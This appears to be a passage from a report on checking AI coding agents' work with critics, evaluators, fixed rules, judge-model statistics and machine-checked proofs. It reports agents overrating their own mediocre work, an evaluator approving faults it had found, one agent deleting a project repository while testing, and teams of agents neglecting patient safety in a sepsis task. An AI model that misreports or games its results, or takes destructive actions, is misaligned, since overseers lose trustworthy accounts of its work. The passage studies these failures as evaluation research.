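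More testing can also damage the work. In the task git-multibranch, an agent must set up a server that publishes a web page from each of two branches, or parallel versions, of a project. Kimi-K2.7-Code set up the server and reported that the whole process worked. The harness then prompted it to run everything again as a user would. The agent uploaded test content to both branches, left it there and failed. In the run without a final self-check, the same model restored the required pages and passed. Qwen3.7-Max, whose opening instructions told it to test its work, also failed the task. It deleted the project's repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that publishes the pages, and its attempt to rebuild everything failed.

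A critic that is not allowed to change the work avoids this kind of damage, but there are some tests it can't run. For example, it can't test an upload to the server, because that would change the server. A harness could remove this limit by giving the critic a copy of the sandbox.

A correct finding can also come too late. In a task about cancelling jobs, GLM-5.2's critic confirmed that the program stopped before the jobs finished cleaning up. The run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent repaired the fault.

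### More context, more rounds and more critics

Two of the four critic designs gave the critic the agent's full session, including its reasoning and the commands it ran, as well as its changes. On Terminal-Bench, adding the session raised the gain by about 2.5 points with either set of instructions. On SWE-bench, it raised the gain by one point with one set and lowered it by 2.7 with the other. It also made the critic 29–43% more expensive, so Zhang and colleagues recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes by default. The session may help more on Terminal-Bench because many of its tasks involve installing or configuring something, which a diff of files can miss. It also exposes the critic to the agent's arguments that the work is correct.

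The researchers then repeated the evaluator pass on Terminal-Bench, or had several critics examine the same work separately before the agent revised it.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

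Extra rounds bring quickly diminishing returns. Allowing a second round costs about $5 per additional task solved, while going from two rounds to four costs about $32 per additional task. Four critics are cheaper than four rounds because the agent receives all the findings at once and revises only once. The critics cost about 14 cents per run in both cases.

The effect of a second round again varied by model, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. The experiment used the critic design that had produced the smallest gain on Terminal-Bench. The best design reached 64.6% with one critic and one round, so better instructions and context may provide much of the benefit of extra rounds.

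### How far the averages can be trusted

With about 90 runs per model on each benchmark, a single run changes a model's score by roughly one point, and a five-point difference for one model could easily be luck. The averages over seven models are steadier, but one model can still have a large effect on them. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points on SWE-bench with a critic, and excluding it lowers the average gains from the four critic designs from 3.9–6.6 points to 1.9–4.8. The best bluff gained 6.7 points for the other six models, more than any critic, but cost about one and a half times as much as the baseline.

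Adding a critic lowered the average score in only five of the 56 combinations of model, benchmark and critic design, by at most 3.4 points. But the researchers had chosen tasks of varying difficulty, with room for scores to rise or fall. A team whose agent already succeeds at nearly all its tasks would gain less.

A third test, of visual work such as games and interactive charts, has a similar weakness. People compared results made with and without a critic, not knowing which was which. They preferred the results made with a critic by a net 13 to 24 points (the share of comparisons won minus the share lost). Most of this came from Qwen3.8-Max, which had a net preference of 71 to 92 points. The other six models averaged 4 to 13 points.

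The experiment also can't show why the separate critic helped, because the critic had a fresh context, a different model and more detailed instructions than the agent. Using a different model can also add false alarms. In Song's experiment with planted errors, a keyword search attributed 187 of the 1,995 false findings by outside models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature specific to the generator did not exist.

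### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Building a whole application takes hours and leaves far more to check. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system that uses three agents to do this. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator tests it.

Anthropic separated the generator from the evaluator because agents confidently praised their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, which has no pass-or-fail test. A separate evaluator also tended to be generous to language-model output, but instructing it to be sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Google separates the same roles in its tools for improving agents. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) explains that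 whatever proposes a fix never grades it, because it would learn to exploit the score.

In the first version of Anthropic's system, the generator built one feature at a time. Before it wrote any code, it proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator objected until the two agreed. For the level editor in a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then opened the application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and checked the database and the requests between the application's parts. It graded the work on four scales, including functionality and visual design. If any grade fell below a fixed minimum, the feature failed and the generator received a list of faults.

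The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. At first it found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious cases. An engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote the instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable. For the visual design work, the engineer also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores.

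A single agent produced a game maker that looked finished, but its game characters did not respond to the keyboard. The three-agent system, which included an evaluator that tested the application in a browser, produced a game that people could play. Prabaker and Wilson (2026) report in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the evaluator found some web addresses led to the wrong part of the program because of the order in which the code listed them. The unit tests had missed this fault. The evaluator also found an error in the delete key's logic.

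The three-agent run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. This one example doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features and nobody tested what the single agent could have done with the same budget.

Even the tuned evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward controls and faults in deeply nested features. The game it approved contained a wall too high for the player to jump. In a later project, a program for composing music, it found that the record button did not record and that users could not drag clips along the timeline. It could not hear the music, however, and Prabaker and Wilson report that the application was well developed but the music was poor.

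How much an evaluator adds also depends on the generator. When Anthropic switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the new model could do more of the work reliably alone, so the engineer replaced the check after each feature with checks at the end of a longer build. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks well within the model's ability, but it still helped with the parts that were hard for the generator.

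### Critics that don't run the work

A critic without tools costs less to run, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Autonomous Code Review*, Shakhabov (2026) had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 review each other's patches for 12 real software problems. The reviewer saw the changes and could reply once, without tools. The model that wrote the patch could then revise it in at most two turns. Four of the 40 completed runs passed the hidden tests before the review, and the same four passed afterwards.

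This design is cleaner in one respect, because it compares the same piece of work before and after review, while Zhang and colleagues compared separate runs. But the conditions were harsh. For nine of the 12 problems, the models received only the title of the problem report, and none of those runs passed. A reviewer is unlikely to supply requirements it has never seen. Review rescued none of the 36 failures, but even if those failures were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rescue rate of up to about 8%.

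Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, had better results with a critic that reads the record of a run, including the output of the agent's commands. The critic starts before the agent hands over its work, and reviews the run at regular intervals and after events such as a repeated action, an error or a claim that the task is complete. Each time, it can let the agent continue or raise a single issue, with evidence and a fixed criterion for when it counts as resolved. Before an issue reaches the agent, an audit rejects it if the evidence does not support it.

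The system then tracks separately whether the agent followed the advice and whether the problem is gone. An agent can add the suggested line of code and still fail the test. For example, if the shop's critic suggested checking earlier refunds, the agent might add a check that reads the wrong database column.

With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, the Opera critic raised the share of tasks solved from 65.9% to 73.8% on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 75.3% to 79.3% on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and from 32.4% to 41.3% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long engineering tasks. Four other kinds of critic also raised the share solved on all three. Opera's lead over the best of them was at most 1.9 points, less than the typical variation between repeated runs.

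The critic in these tests was GPT-5.6-Sol, so part of the gain probably comes from the advice of a more capable model. However, Opera also improved the results when a model acted as its own critic. These results may differ from the failures of 2023 because the critic here can see error messages and test results. The critic did not help the small model Qwen3.5-9B solve any of the DeepSWE tasks, and it solved none without a critic either.

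### Why agents in a team may not correct each other

Agents in a team can review each other's work, so a team might supply its own critics. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both goals was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the minimum for the 95% goal, would already bring the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

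A single agent mostly protected the patients. With a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower than with a single agent for three of the five Claude models tested, and 1 to 5 points lower for the other two.

The researchers tried three forms of review: a reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone. In each, a programmer could not finish a part until the reviewer approved it. None of them reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to test the effect on the whole system and to request changes for any safety concern.

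On average, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model examine the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and leaves the overall result to someone else.

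The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. With this remedy, the teams caught about as many sepsis cases as a single agent. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the remedy brought four of the five models to within a few points of the single agent, and the fifth to within eight.

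These experiments concern a choice between conflicting goals, so the figures may not apply to ordinary programming faults. But the same gap could occur in the shop's code. If one agent writes the check on the refund amount and another writes the code that records payments, each reviewer could approve its own part without anyone testing two refunds on the same order.

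## How should several imperfect checks be combined and their verdicts read?

Checks differ in what they cost and in how certain their verdicts are. It usually pays to run the cheap ones first, because work that fails them never reaches the expensive ones. For example, if a judge model costs 15 cents per change and sends back 15% of changes before a person spends 20 euros' worth of time on each review, it saves nearly 3 euros per change. For the shop, a sensible order would be:

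| Check | Cost | What to do with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, such as whether the code is valid | Milliseconds of computing | Return the work automatically, if the rule is exact |
| Execution: tests, replay and comparison | Seconds to minutes of computing | Return the work with the failing case, unless the test is flaky or its expected result is in doubt |
| Judge model or critic | Usually cents | Look more closely |
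| Person | Minutes to hours of work | Follow the decision |

However, if only a person can say whether the refund limit includes shipping, the shop should ask before running the other checks, because those checks depend on the answer.

### What fixed rules can catch

A fixed rule needs neither a model nor a trial run. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested such rules on shell commands, the typed instructions agents use to run programs. Before a command runs, a checker tests whether the shell can parse it, whether the program it names is installed, and whether the program's help text lists every option used. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds once the checker has stored the lists of options.

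On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised a false alarm on 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two rules caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms, because they test exactly what makes a command invalid. All 198 false alarms came from the rule about options, which flagged valid commands when the checker had failed to find a real option in the help text.

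Similar rules can stop an edit from landing in the wrong place. If an agent asks to replace lines 40 to 52 and someone has since added a line above them, the edit overwrites the wrong lines without an error message. In Althoubi's tests, a shift of one line made such edits corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never corrupted a file, because they failed visibly when the text did not match. A tool that accepted approximate matches but refused doubtful ones made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. Because of this caution, it applied only 51% of the edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive tool.

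These rates come from errors that Althoubi constructed, in equal numbers of four kinds, so the share of errors that exact rules would catch in practice is unknown. The only commands from a real model were 42 valid ones. Fixed rules also cannot tell whether a valid command or edit is a good idea, so the faulty refund function would pass all of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

In Althoubi's test set, 80% of the commands were invalid, and 97.5% of the alarms were right. A working agent makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 commands are invalid and the checker's error rates stay the same:

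| | Invalid commands | Valid commands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 48 | 95 | 143 |
| No alarm | 2 | 855 | 857 |

Now only 48 of the 143 alarms are right, or about a third. The checker is no worse than before, but there are 19 valid commands for every invalid one, so even a small error rate on the valid commands produces many alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 commands were invalid, about 9% of the alarms would be right. In general, if a share *b* of the work is wrong, and a check catches a share *r* of the wrong work and rejects a share *f* of the right work, then

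share of alarms that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms therefore raises the share of alarms that are correct much more than catching the last few errors does. In the example, even if a checker caught all 50 invalid commands, only 34% of its alarms would be correct. Halving the false alarm rate to 5% would raise the share to 50%.

Althoubi's remedy is to let only the exact rules block a command, while a doubtful option produces a warning that the agent can override. The checker also gives no warning about one ambiguous kind of option, which cuts false alarms to 7.0%. This change loses no detections in the test, but the test contained no errors of that kind. With the same mix of errors, the agent's 1,000 commands would lead to 25 justified blocks and about 90 warnings, 23 of them correct. A false warning only briefly delays the agent, whereas a false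 block would stop valid work. Even the exact rules need some exceptions, because the check for installed programs does not recognize user-defined shortcuts.

### When a failure should go to a person

Suppose 100 of the shop's next 1,000 changes are faulty. Its tests catch 60% of the faulty changes and fail 2% of the sound ones. Its judge model catches 70% and fails 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the shop's choice of rule has these effects:

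| Rule for releasing a change | Faulty changes released | Sound changes held up |
|---|---|---|
| Either check passes it | 58 | 2 |
| The tests pass it | 40 | 18 |
| The judge passes it | 30 | 90 |
| Both checks pass it | 12 | 106 |

Requiring both checks to pass suits payment code, where a released fault does far more harm than a delay. The figure of 12 is optimistic, though, because checks that share blind spots miss more faults.

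A majority vote makes little sense when the checks answer different questions. If a test shows that two refunds of 60 euros go through on a 100-euro order, approval from two judge models does not outweigh that result. The test could still be wrong, but a reviewer would have to examine its expected result to find out.

The shop could also handle failures differently depending on which check caught them. It could return the 78 changes that fail the tests to the agent, along with the failing cases, and send the 116 that pass the tests but fail the judge to a person. That person would review 116 changes instead of 1,000, and 28 of the 116 would be faulty.

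But three out of four of those alarms are false, and a reviewer who has learned to expect this may stop reading closely. If the reviewer mistakenly approved half of the 28 faulty changes, 26 faulty changes would go live, including those the judge missed. A more lenient judge might do better. If it caught 55% of faulty changes and failed 3% of sound ones, the reviewer would get about 48 changes, 22 of them faulty. If the lighter load let the reviewer catch all 22, only 18 faulty changes would go live. These numbers are invented, but they show why the shop should measure what its reviewers catch as well as what the judge catches.

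Reviewers can be overwhelmed even when most alarms are right. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By May 22, 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 90.8% of them. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the rest, and the company attributes this backlog to a shortage of people. The firms filter the findings before maintainers see them, but repairs still take time. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 629.

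### Retrying until a check accepts

When a check rejects an answer, the generator can try again until an answer passes. Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the check accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 18 of the 26 accepted answers, or 69%, are right. Retrying makes it more likely that some answer passes, but because every new attempt has the same odds, it doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

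| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 20 | 69% | 31% | 0.2% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If a single attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability *a* and an accepted answer of any kind with probability *s*, the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most *N* attempts is

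(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so *a* / *s* is a ceiling. Here the ceiling is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. Only a better generator or a better check can raise it.

The argument comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 solutions for each of a set of short programming problems, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries, because too many of their solutions that passed the original tests were wrong.

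An answer that passes on the twentieth attempt is also less trustworthy than one that passes on the first, because hard requests are the ones that take many attempts. If the generator is right only 2% of the time on a hard request, only 16% of its accepted answers are right. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct solution one point and subtracted up to eight points for each wrong one that passed. With this scoring, the best limit on attempts was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing, and it was zero for some weak models.

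Iyengar tested the argument on more models and tasks, and confirmed that a better generator's mistakes are harder for a fixed set of tests to catch. On one benchmark, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. These are shares of wrong programs, whereas the finding about weak models concerns shares of accepted programs, so the two results are compatible. Suppose the weak model is right on 10% of attempts and the strong one on 90%, and all right programs pass the tests. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

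Adding votes from judge models does not necessarily raise the ceiling either. Iyengar compared one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random from a pool of eight models. On a set of maths problems, a single verdict accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones, while the majority accepted 53.4% and 95.5%. The ceiling rises only if acceptance of right answers grows by a larger factor than acceptance of wrong ones, which did not happen here. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the majority usually accepted them too. On difficult science questions, where judges disagreed more about wrong answers, using nine verdicts raised the share of problems solved by up to 4.8 percentage points.

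A strict check can reduce success if there is no second attempt. In data from a coding agent, releasing the agent's only patch for each problem solved 32.5% of the problems. Releasing it only if a judge model scored it at least 0.5 solved 25.1%, because the judge also rejected correct patches. The filter helped when there were several patches to choose from. This measure of success treats a missing patch and a wrong patch as equally bad, but for refunds the shop would rather have no patch than a wrong one.

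### Correcting a measured pass rate

A judge's errors also distort any total based on its verdicts. Suppose the shop's judge passes 80% of a large batch of changes. Earlier tests showed that it accepts 95% of right changes and rejects 60% of wrong ones. The observed pass rate *p* is then a mixture: 95% of the right changes plus 40% of the wrong ones. If *q₁* is the share of right work that the judge accepts and *q₀* the share of wrong work that it rejects, the true share of right work is

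θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the shop's figures, this is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. At that rate, 727 of 1,000 changes are right and 273 are wrong. The judge accepts 691 of the right ones and 109 of the wrong ones, for a total of 800, which matches the 0.80 in the formula.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians published in 1978. The raw figure from the shop's judge is too high when the true rate is below about 89% and too low when it is above that. This is because an excellent batch contains few wrong changes for the judge to accept by mistake, but many right ones to reject by mistake.

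The shop can learn the judge's two error rates only by having people label some of the work the judge has graded. By the formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, 200 changes chosen at random and labelled would leave the shop's estimate uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction, even if the judge had graded an unlimited number. Getting within 5 points would take about 500 labelled changes. In the paper's own example, about 200 labelled items are enough for a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide, but that example is unusually favourable because its corrected rate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off.

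With 500 labels, however, the shop could estimate the share of right changes to within about 4 points by counting the right ones in the labelled sample, without using the judge. For a judge this weak, the correction is useful only if the shop can reuse the labels for later batches. The formula still works if those batches contain more or fewer faults, as long as the judge still accepts 95% of right changes and rejects 60% of wrong ones.

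That may stop being true when the generator changes. If the judge rejected only 40% of a new generator's wrong changes, a pass rate of 80% would mean 57% were right, but the old figures would still give 73%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one set of labels for several models unless there is good reason to think the judge treats them alike. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

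The correction applies only to the total. It does not identify the 109 wrong changes among the 800 that the judge passed.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof checker avoids several of these problems. Someone states a property in a formal language, a model writes a proof that the code has that property, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. The same files always get the same verdict. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to the retry ceiling. If a check never accepts a wrong answer, *a* equals *s* and the ceiling is 100%.

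Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which look for crashes but cover only the inputs they try. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covers 239 such tests. For each one, Claude proved that the program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. The kernel of Rocq, a widely used proof system, checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and patched some libraries before proving them safe.

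A missing proof is weaker evidence than a proof, because a program may satisfy a property that nobody has proved. Anthropic also published properties that it had not managed to prove.

The proofs rely on a description of how the processor and the Linux operating system behave. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, credits the project with proving facts about the compiled programs, which removes the need to trust the compiler. But a mistake in the description of the machine, in the definitions or in the proof system could still undermine a proof. Using several checkers reduces the risk from mistakes in the proof system. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers have accepted Claude's 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

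Faults can also lie in parts of a system that no proof covers. kirancodes.me describes how ten agents built a version of the compression library zlib and proved it correct in Lean, another proof system. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relays the results of testing it with Claude's help. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the library's own code. They did find two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover, including one in the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

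A larger gap is that even a sound proof may establish a property other than the one that matters. The faulty refund function never crashes, so a proof like those for the 123 libraries would not reveal the fault. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that when a program breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, it rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. To catch such a mistake, someone has to write the rule down. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files released by OpenAI did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

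If the shop stated its rule as "no refund exceeds the price of the order", the checker would always pass the faulty function, because the function satisfies that rule. The rule "the refunds on an order never add up to more than its price" would expose the fault, but a function that refuses every refund satisfies it too. The shop therefore also needs to require that a refund succeeds if it is no larger than what remains of the price after earlier refunds.

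Trying the property on examples before proving anything can reveal such gaps. Vempaty and colleagues, whose experiments showed that some accepted proofs establish little, describe a method that turns the property into a small program and runs it on results already known to be right or wrong. For the shop, two completed refunds of 60 euros on a 100-euro order should violate the property, and so should refusing a 40-euro refund after a single refund of 60 euros.

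People still have to read the definitions and decide whether they mean what the shop wants. Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic software, reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that this was harder than producing the proofs. Its staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a person could check them line by line. Keles recommends naming the proved properties instead of calling a whole program "formally verified".
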